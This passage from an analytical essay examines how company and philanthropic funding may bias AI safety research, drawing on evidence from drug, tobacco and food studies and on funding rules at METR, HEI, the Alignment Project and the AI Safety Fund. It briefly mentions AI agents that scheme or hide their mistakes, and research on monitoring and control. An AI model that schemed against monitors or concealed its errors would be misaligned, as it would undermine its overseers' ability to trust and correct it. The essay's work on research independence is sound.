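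A week later Anthropic announced terms for METR that were much closer to what Amodei had proposed. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

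METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system, and the others have weaker rights. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A new evaluator that hopes to move up a tier therefore has a reason to be agreeable.

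Even METR cannot stop a release, and Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. These arrangements can be short, as with the eight-week agreement with METR that Protos reported in September. METR could probably replace any one of its donors, including one with Anthropic shares, but not its access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic's power to end that access therefore probably threatens METR's independence more than its donors' investments do.

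## What studies have measured about funding and findings

The dispute over METR concerns only one organisation, so even a close look at it can't show how often money changes findings. Researchers have to compare many studies with different sponsors to measure that. Most of these comparisons come from other fields, and nearly all share a weakness.

If 65 of 100 company-funded papers conclude that coding agents are safe to use unsupervised, but only 50 of 100 papers without company money do, the difference is a funding effect. The grants may have led researchers to choose easier tests or tone down their summaries. The company may also have given its grants to people who already trusted the agents and would have written the same papers anyway. Either explanation could produce these percentages.

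The remedies differ, though. A rule against companies editing drafts would help if money changes what researchers write, but it wouldn't prevent the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, in which a company picks sympathetic researchers and then leaves them alone.

### Separating selection from influence

A lottery would separate the two explanations best. If a funder drew lots among acceptable applicants, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does for some grants, winners and losers would hold similar views on average before the draw. Any later difference between their papers, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the grant. But a lottery would miss part of the funder's influence, because losers as well as winners tailor their proposals to the funder before the draw.

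Few funders award grants by lottery, so economists look for cases where chance affected who got funded. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared scientists who had sent the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposals of equal quality but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on its budget. Researchers can also follow the same people before and after their funding changes. This is weaker evidence, because those people's opinions may already have been changing, which may be why a funder noticed them.

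The best-known studies of sponsors and conclusions do neither. They compare finished papers.

### Conclusions about drugs, smoke and soft drinks

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50% of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, which would mean 67% compared with 50%.

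Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Even if the figures are right, a company may mostly sponsor trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. That would raise the number of favourable results without biasing any trial.

The review also found that conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83. Companies testing only promising drugs would not explain this, because they should get good results and conclusions to match. The finding suggests that some authors described their results too favourably, although they may have been enthusiastic about the drugs before the company paid them.

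The sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on most of the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment. One way to get a favourable result from a careful trial is to choose a weak comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview that found most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a carefully run trial of this kind doesn't show whether a competitor's drug is better. An AI company could similarly pay for a careful comparison of its new model with its own previous one.

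AI safety research is mostly about harm, and the Cochrane review provides little evidence on whether sponsorship affects findings about harm. Only four papers in the review compared results on side effects. Their combined risk ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harm anywhere from about a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

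Tobacco research did deal with harm, and the reported difference is large. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 94% concluded that passive smoking isn't harmful, compared with 13% of the 75 others, so affiliated authors reached that conclusion about seven times as often. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* describes their reviews as 88 times more likely to reach it, but 88 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

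The odds of a conclusion are the number of reviews that reached it divided by the number that didn't. The percentages imply that 29 affiliated reviews found no harm and 2 found some, while 10 of the other reviews found no harm and 65 found some. The odds of finding no harm were therefore about 94 times as high for affiliated reviews. Barnes and Bero's figure of 88 is a little lower because it adjusts for other differences between the reviews. An odds ratio can be far larger than a risk ratio when a conclusion is common in one group, so the tobacco odds ratio of 88 isn't directly comparable with the Cochrane risk ratio of 1.34.

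Even a sevenfold difference doesn't prove that the tobacco industry changed anyone's mind. Ten reviews by unaffiliated authors also found no harm, so a company could have found an expert who already agreed with it. Affiliated authors also weren't necessarily paid for that particular review. Readers usually couldn't check, because three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding.

Documents can sometimes show influence that statistics can't. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a review, paid for by the tobacco industry, whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed before publication. The published conclusion suited the sponsor. Academics' final say over what they publish, which defenders of industry money cite as a safeguard, didn't prevent this. The case is strong evidence about one article, but it can't show how common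 such changes are.

Food research shows a similar pattern to the drug trials. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. Among 35 intervention studies, none of the 16 sponsored only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

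Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits than studies without industry funding. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drug. The average effect, on the scale the paper used, was 1.99 in 23 studies without industry money and 0.67 in 12 with mixed funding. Only three studies had industry money alone, and their average was 0.73. A possible explanation is that a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials wants to know whether the drug works, whereas a university scientist may find a large effect easier to publish.

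Before releasing a model, an AI company may want its testers to find every serious fault, because an undetected one could be very costly. Once the model is on sale, the same company would prefer outsiders to report good news. The effect of funding on findings might therefore depend on when the test takes place and who will read the results, as well as on who pays.

### What it takes to change the subject

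Food industry funding may also influence which topics get studied. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that in one sample of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. Comparing these figures with those for publicly funded projects would show how much of the difference is due to the industry.

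Myers tried to measure how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics. He studied NIH competitions that each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Winners published more than comparable applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the requested subject. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate the price of a change of direction. If many scientists ignore a well-funded competition slightly outside their field, moving must be hard for them. He estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million for a 30% change in subject, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a fairly small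 change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding.

Scientists respond much more readily to funding calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. So a funder that wants more work on a topic will usually find it cheaper to pay people who already study it than to get others to switch. Funders may therefore shape research agendas largely by selecting which researchers can hire staff and train students.

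Getting researchers to change subject probably takes less money in AI safety. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new equipment and years of retraining, while someone who tests chatbots for bias can test them for deception with many of the same tools. Many applicants for safety grants are also at the start of their careers and have little earlier work to abandon. Filippa Lentzos worries that Coefficient's money drew experienced biosecurity researchers towards global catastrophes, and those researchers are more like the scientists Myers studied. By his estimates, a large and permanent move is less likely unless the funding continues, as it has in her field.

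According to the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), scientists who pursue targeted grants seem to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of steering them.

Changing the source of funding can also change what researchers produce. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina et al., 2023) followed researchers at 22 American universities through large, temporary cuts in federal funding for their fields. Private money replaced part of the loss. The researchers published less, especially basic research, but patented more, and companies more often owned the patents.

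This design avoids much of the selection problem, because a federal cut affects the people in a field whatever they think of companies. However, companies still chose whom to fund, and a smaller total budget could alone explain the drop in publications. The extra patents are harder to explain by a lack of money, and suggest that private funding pushed the work towards results that companies could own. But the study measured only patents and publications, so it can't show whether the researchers' conclusions became more favourable to the companies.

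### The studies closest to AI safety

Several studies count how many AI researchers have ties to technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined company funding of computer science faculty. They also found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025).

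Most papers in a field can have an author with company ties even if most researchers take no company money. If one author in five has a tie, and ties are spread at random, a paper with four authors has a 59% chance of including at least one author with a tie (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). The share of papers with ties therefore rises with the number of authors per paper, even if companies fund nobody new.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) measured industry ties and their disclosure in a neighbouring field. They searched public records to see whether the researchers behind 295 papers in leading journals had recently received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found ties for 21% of the researchers and 49% of the papers. Fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them.

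The study also sorted the papers into five topics. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work as a whole. That suits the companies, because it puts more attention on users than on the design of the product. But experiments on false headlines are also easier to run than experiments on an entire platform, so companies may just be supporting feasible work. The study doesn't compare what the tied and untied papers concluded.

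Gnewuch and Ruas studied AI research in general, using 49,811 papers from ten top conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% acknowledged company funding. These papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. Companies may make papers more visible, or they may fund laboratories that were already prominent. The link between funding type and citations is weak. Gnewuch and Ruas say funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they seem to have taken this figure from a correlation of 0.133. The correlation must be squared to give the share of variation, which is then less than 2%.

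Their headline comparison is also misleading. They report that 12% of company-funded papers are highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% of papers in the other two groups. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. If two groups have equally good papers, the larger one has a higher index, so its papers need more citations to count as highly cited and a smaller percentage of them qualify. This favors the company-funded group, which is by far the smallest of the three.

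The paper's title also mentions greater insularity. Company-funded papers give about two percentage points more of their citations to other company-funded papers than the average across the three groups. But the other two groups favour papers with their own kind of funding even more strongly, so these results offer little evidence that company funding makes research uniquely insular.

Credits may have a clearer effect on methods. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, used language models to sort 104,226 scientific papers by their funding and by how they used AI. Papers that acknowledged cloud or model credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, while publicly funded papers were more likely to. This could be because credits make researchers dependent on closed models, the concern raised earlier, or simply because researchers who want to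 study a closed model apply for its developer's credits. The study can't separate these explanations, and it can't separate company grants from philanthropic ones because it counts both as private funding.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these comparisons that is specifically about safety. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies preferred pre-release work, as described earlier. According to the paper, research on ethics and bias now comes only from universities.

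Strauss and colleagues also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems. They credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, which gave totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Subject of the search | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
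| Medical settings | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Altogether, 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mention any of these subjects. By this measure, universities neglect the risks of models already in use nearly as much as companies do, though Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect them severely. The share of papers covering false statements and coding errors was twice as high for companies as for universities. Customers notice those faults, so a company has a commercial reason to fix them.

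The largest gaps, in medicine and misinformation, could reflect companies' reluctance to publish bad news or the universities' easier access to relevant experts, since several have medical schools. A keyword search also misses papers that use other terms. Overall, 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

The main limitation of Strauss and colleagues' study as evidence about funding is that it compared employers rather than funders, so a Stanford paper that OpenAI paid for would count as academic. Their results are good evidence that company researchers choose somewhat different topics, but they can't show whether a company grant moves a university group towards those topics.

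### Comparing AI safety papers by funder

No published study seems to compare the conclusions of AI safety papers by funder, although a small or very recent one could be easy to miss. Researchers could do such a study with public papers and a modest budget.

A study of funding and findings could start with papers that test named commercial models for a particular harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users. Two readers, without knowing the authors, funders or model names, would score each paper's results and conclusions separately, from "serious problem" to "reassuring". Comparing the two scores would test whether funded authors describe their findings more favourably than the results justify, as some drug researchers seem to. The main outcome would be the percentage of papers with a reassuring conclusion.

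The comparison group would be papers that tested the same models for the same behaviour, by authors without recent support from the developer. The models have to match because funded researchers may get early access to newer models, which may actually be safer. For philanthropic funders, the study should look for the opposite bias, because a foundation that fears catastrophe might receive more alarming conclusions. Taking no company money does not by itself make its grantees neutral.

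Papers that test several companies' models allow an even better comparison, because the researchers could check whether OpenAI's model ranks higher against its competitors in papers with OpenAI's support than in other papers. A higher ranking would suggest favouritism towards the sponsor, since someone who is generally relaxed about AI would judge every model leniently.

Detecting a difference between 50% and 65% would take about 170 papers in each group by the usual statistical standards, and more if many came from the same few laboratories, because papers from the same laboratory tend to resemble each other. Strauss and colleagues' 1,178 papers suggest that a sample of this size is achievable, although many safety papers don't test a named model.

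Finding out who funded the papers would be harder than finding the papers. In their social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that only 14% of the editors' years of company funding appeared in public records. Undisclosed funding makes a real difference between funded and independent papers look smaller. Suppose 65 of 100 funded papers are reassuring, compared with 50 of 100 independent ones. If half the funded papers don't disclose their support, a researcher will count 150 papers as independent, and about 55% of those will be reassuring, so a true gap of 15 percentage points will look like 10. Whoever runs the study would therefore have to ask authors directly about grants, credits, model access and fellowships.

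To separate selection from influence, the readers would also score each author's earlier papers. The result might look like this invented example:

| Share of papers with a reassuring conclusion | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who received company money | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
| Authors who did not | 48% | 50% | +2 points |

The groups differ by 15 points after the grants. They already differed by seven points beforehand, so the company had picked people whose work was more reassuring. The other eight points could be the effect of the money. Comparing the groups before and after the grants requires roughly four times as many papers for the same precision. It also leaves out people with no earlier work, who are common in AI safety.

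If funders shared their scores for applicants who narrowly won or narrowly lost, researchers could compare the two groups' later papers. The groups should be similar, so a difference between their papers would be more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. Large calls for proposals have plenty of applicants who narrowly miss out. The researchers should also follow each grant to see whether it led to a paper, because a sample of published papers can't include suppressed results.

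Language models could do some of the sorting. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's models to classify papers, including OpenAI's own. This poses little risk when the task is to identify a paper's topic, but it would be a bad idea to let a company's model judge whether a paper makes that company look safe.

If the study compared 170 papers in each group and found no difference, an effect as large as the one in drug research would be unlikely. A smaller bias could still be missed, because reliably detecting a gap of five percentage points would take about 1,600 papers in each group.

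## Rules that keep research independent of its funders

Nobody knows how often funding changes the findings of AI safety research, so researchers must choose protections without knowing which kind of influence is most common. Most protections stop only one or two kinds. Suppose a company that makes a coding agent offers to pay a university group that wants to measure how often the agent hides its mistakes.

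### What each protection blocks

Disclosure is the easiest protection to adopt. If a research group names the company that funded its paper, readers can be more sceptical, and other researchers can later compare funded papers with independent ones. But the company can still choose the topic, pick a friendly group or ask for changes to the paper.

Disclosure also does little for people who see only the headline. Two epidemiologists finished a study of second-hand smoke with money from the Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies paid for, after another funder stopped supporting them. In 2003 they concluded that their data didn't support a causal link between exposure and deaths from smoking-related diseases, although comprehensive reviews find that second-hand smoke raises the risks by 20% to 30%. Newspapers quickly and widely cited their article, even though it carried a long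 statement about its funding. The main scientific objection was that the data had no truly unexposed comparison group, and readers couldn't have learned that from the funding statement.

A declared conflict can give false assurance, because readers may assume that somebody has dealt with it. The UK government publishes the business interests of the AI Security Institute's chair, who also had to accept limits on his investments under an agreement dating from his appointment in June 2023.

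A contractual right to publish stops the company from vetoing or rewriting the paper. The company can still refuse the next grant, and the group knows this while it writes. A sponsor can also benefit from honest work. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a 1990s feature, reported on a dispute about unconditional tobacco grants. Defenders said the grants were crucial for young researchers who struggled to get federal money. Critics answered that even researchers who kept their independence could help the industry claim that the dangers of smoking were in doubt.

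A firewall is a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about projects, results and publication. If outside scientists choose the projects, a company that funds research can't favour groups whose methods tend to produce reassuring results. But if the company writes the list of topics, the scientists can only choose among projects that fit it. The company can also end the whole programme. METR goes further than a firewall by refusing AI companies' money, though it still needs access to their models.

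A long unrestricted grant lets a research group choose its own questions and publish a result that is awkward for the funder in the second year without risking salaries in the third. By the fifth year of a five-year grant, the group needs a renewal and is as exposed as it was at the start. The funder can reduce this pressure by deciding on renewal two years before the money runs out. The funder still chooses who gets such a grant, and it can't easily stop paying if the work is poor.

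A group with an endowment doesn't need to renew its grants, but endowments are expensive. A group that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs $125 million to support a budget of $5 million. The same money could support five such groups for five years, and a donor who expects dangerous AI within a decade would probably prefer to spend it that way. The founding donor can also shape the group's work for a long time by writing its mission and choosing the first trustees. If the endowment consists of shares in an AI company, the group will have a financial interest in that company's success.

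Pooled funds make it harder for one donor to reward or punish a particular research group. They don't help if all the donors want the same result, and a donor who supplies half the money can still threaten to withdraw it.

A compulsory levy would prevent AI companies from withdrawing funding when they dislike a researcher's findings. If they had to pay 0.1% of their revenue and their combined revenue was $100 billion, researchers would get $100 million a year whatever they found. In 2025 Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a compulsory levy, part of which pays for research. Companies can still lobby over a levy's rate and over who spends the money.

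The main objection to a levy is that it gives the government influence over the research. A ministry that has promised voters an AI boom may not want to fund a study of the boom's harms. A levy would therefore also need a firewall between ministers and the research.

### What a 30% cap costs

A group can also cap the share of its budget that comes from any one source, so that it could survive losing a donor. If a group with a planned budget of $5 million sets a cap of 30%, it can accept only $1.5 million from a donor who offers $3 million. It has to raise the other $3.5 million from at least three other donors, since the cap applies to them too.

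If the others have promised only $2 million, the group can't accept even $1.5 million from the large donor, because that would be 43% of its $3.5 million budget. The most it can accept depends on what it raises elsewhere, as with the limits that some of Coefficient's grantees set. With a 30% limit, it can accept about 43 cents from the large donor for each dollar from other sources.

| Money from other donors | Most the group can accept from the large donor | Total budget | Part of the offer it refuses |
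|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $0.86m | $2.86m | $2.14m |
| $3m | $1.29m | $4.29m | $1.71m |
| $3.5m | $1.5m | $5m | $1.5m |
| $7m | $3m | $10m | None |

If the group has $2 million from other donors, the cap costs it $2.14 million a year, enough for about ten researchers at $200,000 each. If the donor later left, the group would lose 30% of its budget under the cap, compared with 60% if it had accepted the whole offer, but it would have $2 million left in both cases. The capped group would have fewer people to dismiss, mainly because it would have hired fewer. That makes a threat from the donor less frightening, but $2.14 million a year is a lot to give up if the donor would never have made one.

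The donor could offer the $3 million as a matching grant instead. Coefficient Giving occasionally offers one-to-one matches, but a full one-to-one match would bring the donor's share to 50%, which is over the cap, so this group could use only 43 cents of each matching dollar. The offer could still persuade other people to give. If they gave $1 million, the group's budget would rise by $1.43 million, and $1.5 million would bring it to the full $5 million. If those people would have given anyway, the match adds nothing to what they give. The donor could also spread the $3 million over two years, which would fit the cap if other donors gave $3.5 million each year.

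Caps also favour groups that are good at fundraising. A famous laboratory can probably find four donors, but a new group in a city with no other safety researchers may have only one, and a strict cap would stop it from starting. Funders could avoid this by applying the cap only from a group's third or fourth year.

A group with many donors may still depend on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters and presents their diversity as a way to stay independent, but it gives no amounts, so one could be supplying most of the money. Several donors may also follow the same adviser. A useful cap on funding from any one source would therefore group money by who decides where it goes.

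### Two institutes with industry money

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) would exceed a 30% cap. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry set it up in 1980 to study the harm done by vehicle emissions, and each provides half of its core funds (Heierbacher, *Health Effects Institute (United States)*, 2010). The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2018).

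The Center for Indoor Air Research had more funders than HEI. Three cigarette companies, Lorillard, Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds, founded it in the late 1980s, and if they paid equal shares, each supplied a third of its money. But HEI has a much better reputation, so the number of funders doesn't explain the difference.

Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) can influence its broad priorities but don't choose the projects. According to *About HEI*, government, industry, academics, non-governmental organisations and communities help guide the priorities, while independent experts select, oversee and review the research. One committee chooses studies and follows their progress, and a separate one reviews the work, so the scientists who chose a study don't make the final judgement on whether it succeeded. HEI Energy, an offshoot that studies oil and gas development, copies this structure.

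The Health Effects Institute (HEI) also avoids taking policy positions based on its science. Its board worried that people would read later results as support for any position the institute had taken, according to HEI slides.

The best-known test of these rules was the reanalysis of the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found higher death rates where the air was dirtier. The EPA used this study and one based on American Cancer Society data to justify tighter limits on fine particles. Industry critics wanted to check the data, which the researchers had kept confidential. The EPA, industry and Congress called for a reanalysis, and the Health Effects Institute arranged an independent one with access to all the data.

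The reanalysis, published in 2000, broadly confirmed the original findings. Industry had asked for the check before anyone knew the result, which turned out to be unwelcome to the vehicle makers, who paid half of HEI's core budget. But the result suited the EPA, HEI's other funder, so this case shows only that HEI could disappoint one of the two.

A later HEI trial is a better test of the institute's independence from the EPA. Researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone to settle doubts about its effects on the heart and blood vessels, and found no clear evidence of harm. That result was less useful to the EPA, which regulates ozone, than evidence of harm would have been.

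On paper, the Center for Indoor Air Research also had independent scientists in charge. Its pamphlet *Supported Studies* (1990) described a Science Advisory Board that set the research agenda, and one of the board's members was an associate dean at the Harvard School of Public Health.

But the center had a second track, in which tobacco executives awarded projects directly. These "special-reviewed" projects were more likely than those the scientists chose to concern second-hand smoke. They were also more likely to produce evidence the industry could use against smoking restrictions, according to Akarinohon's encyclopedia entry *Center for Indoor Air Research*.

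The scientists' track served the industry differently, by funding research that could draw attention away from cigarettes. TobaccoTactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* quotes the center's aim of widening interest "beyond the misplaced emphasis solely on environmental tobacco smoke" (second-hand smoke). A researcher could win a grant fairly, do an honest study of another indoor pollutant, and still help the industry in this way. The center paid for at least 244 published studies from 1989 to 1999, and many of them may have been sound.

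The most important difference between the two institutes is probably that HEI's funders have opposing interests. The EPA has to defend its limits, and vehicle makers have to pay to meet them, so each has a reason to watch for favours to the other. None of the cigarette companies had a reason to object if the center played down the dangers of second-hand smoke. HEI's sponsors also had no separate track for projects they chose themselves, and a second group of scientists checked HEI's research.

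A comparison of two institutes can't show which of these differences mattered most. If the tobacco companies had closed the executives' track, the scientists would still have been working for an institute designed to divert attention from the harms of smoking. Much of the praise for HEI also comes from HEI itself and from the EPA, one of its funders. Careful governance may also have slowed HEI's work. Six years after its founding, HEI had completed only four projects and had 49 under way, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by GAO, Congress's auditor. Some of that delay presumably came from setting up a new institute.

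### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project has a wider range of funders than HEI, including AI companies, foundations, venture investors, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million total, so it would fall under a 30% cap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives no amounts for Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon Web Services, so readers cannot calculate the companies' combined share.

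The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). For three or four weeks, institute researchers called research sponsors helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. The sponsors couldn't sit on the final assessment panel, because they might have argued for the applicants they had helped. A selection board then made the funding decisions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

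This separates applicants reasonably well from the staff who advised them, but funders are less well separated from projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025) allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria", so a corporate funder could give a low score to a proposal that might embarrass it. The guidance doesn't specify how much such a score would count, and there is no public evidence that any company has done this.

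OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and that the grant lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. Applications closed in September 2025, and the institute planned to make decisions in November. The government announced OpenAI's contribution the following February, on the same day as the 60 grants. OpenAI therefore probably had little chance to affect the shortlist, though outsiders can't tell whether it saw the list of projects before committing its money.

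OpenAI's statement also covers only its own grant. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the fund since its launch, when applicants were still writing their proposals. OpenAI could score applications too in a future round, unless the institute changed the rule.

The UK AI Security Institute sets out the topics it wants studied in *Our priority research areas*. It asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. It welcomes projects outside its detailed list. It also suggests that applicants look for ideas in the agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This advice could make proposals more like the work these organisations already do.

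Seven expert advisers are supposed to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Most are professors:

- Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, Marcelo Mattar of New York University and Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley are listed with academic posts.
- Zico Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and is also on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.
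- Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first 60 grants.
- Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research.
- Sydney Levine appears as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, with the note "TBC" beside her name.

Kolter was already an adviser when the project launched, months before OpenAI joined the funders, so he didn't get the role through OpenAI's funding. There is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero, whose plan for a safer kind of AI fits the project's aims well. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, but in its published guidance it doesn't name the members of the assessment panel or the selection board, or say whether anyone recused themselves. Barring every adviser's organisation would exclude some of the best applicants in a small field, but the institute could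 easily publish a list of recusals.

Protection for publication is weaker still. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that they should check before sharing results. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it and to let others use it. DSIT's standard grant agreement defines confidential information to include information developed during the funded work, which, read broadly, could cover a study's results. A cautious researcher would want an explicit right to publish, but the institute says the terms of its own grants aren't negotiable.

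The payment terms are nearly the opposite of those of a long unrestricted grant. DSIT reviews each grant monthly and pays after the work is done, and the agreement allows termination on 30 working days' notice even without a breach. The institute recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the project's grants in general. These terms protect taxpayers from paying for work that isn't done, but they give a small group little security if it falls out with its funder. There is no sign that the institute has used them to punish a group for its results.

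Researchers also can't rely on another round of grants. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute and the government said a second round would open that summer, but by August the institute considered a similar programme unlikely that year. Someone who had turned down company money in the hope of a grant from that round would have had to find other funding.

### The AI Safety Fund

When the AI Safety Fund began in late 2023, an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed and oversaw it and acted as an intermediary between the AI companies and the researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the fund, as did Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, then took over the management.

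The Forum now appears to control who receives grants. It says it chose its latest 11 grantees through "a rigorous review process", but it names no outside panel. The process may well include independent reviewers. The calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge, so Meridian may also have made some of the choices.

Some of the 11 projects could produce results that the Forum's members wouldn't like. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, and SecureBio is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The grants total more than $5 million, an average of roughly $460,000. These grants are good evidence that the fund has supported research that could produce unwelcome results, but weaker evidence of what it will support under the Forum's management.

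The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that deal with "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. If the Forum, as the companies' association, decides both which bottlenecks are urgent and who gets the grants, it will have the same two powers that the tobacco executives had over their special projects. There is no evidence that the Forum is using those powers for a similar purpose, and AI companies have a stronger interest in finding dangerous faults early than cigarette makers had in studying smoke. But researchers who take the money will find it harder to convince a sceptic that their sponsors had no say.

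The Forum could restore much of the old firewall by letting outside scientists choose the grants and publishing their names. Copying HEI would be harder, because a government agency with reasons to distrust the companies would have to pay half the cost.
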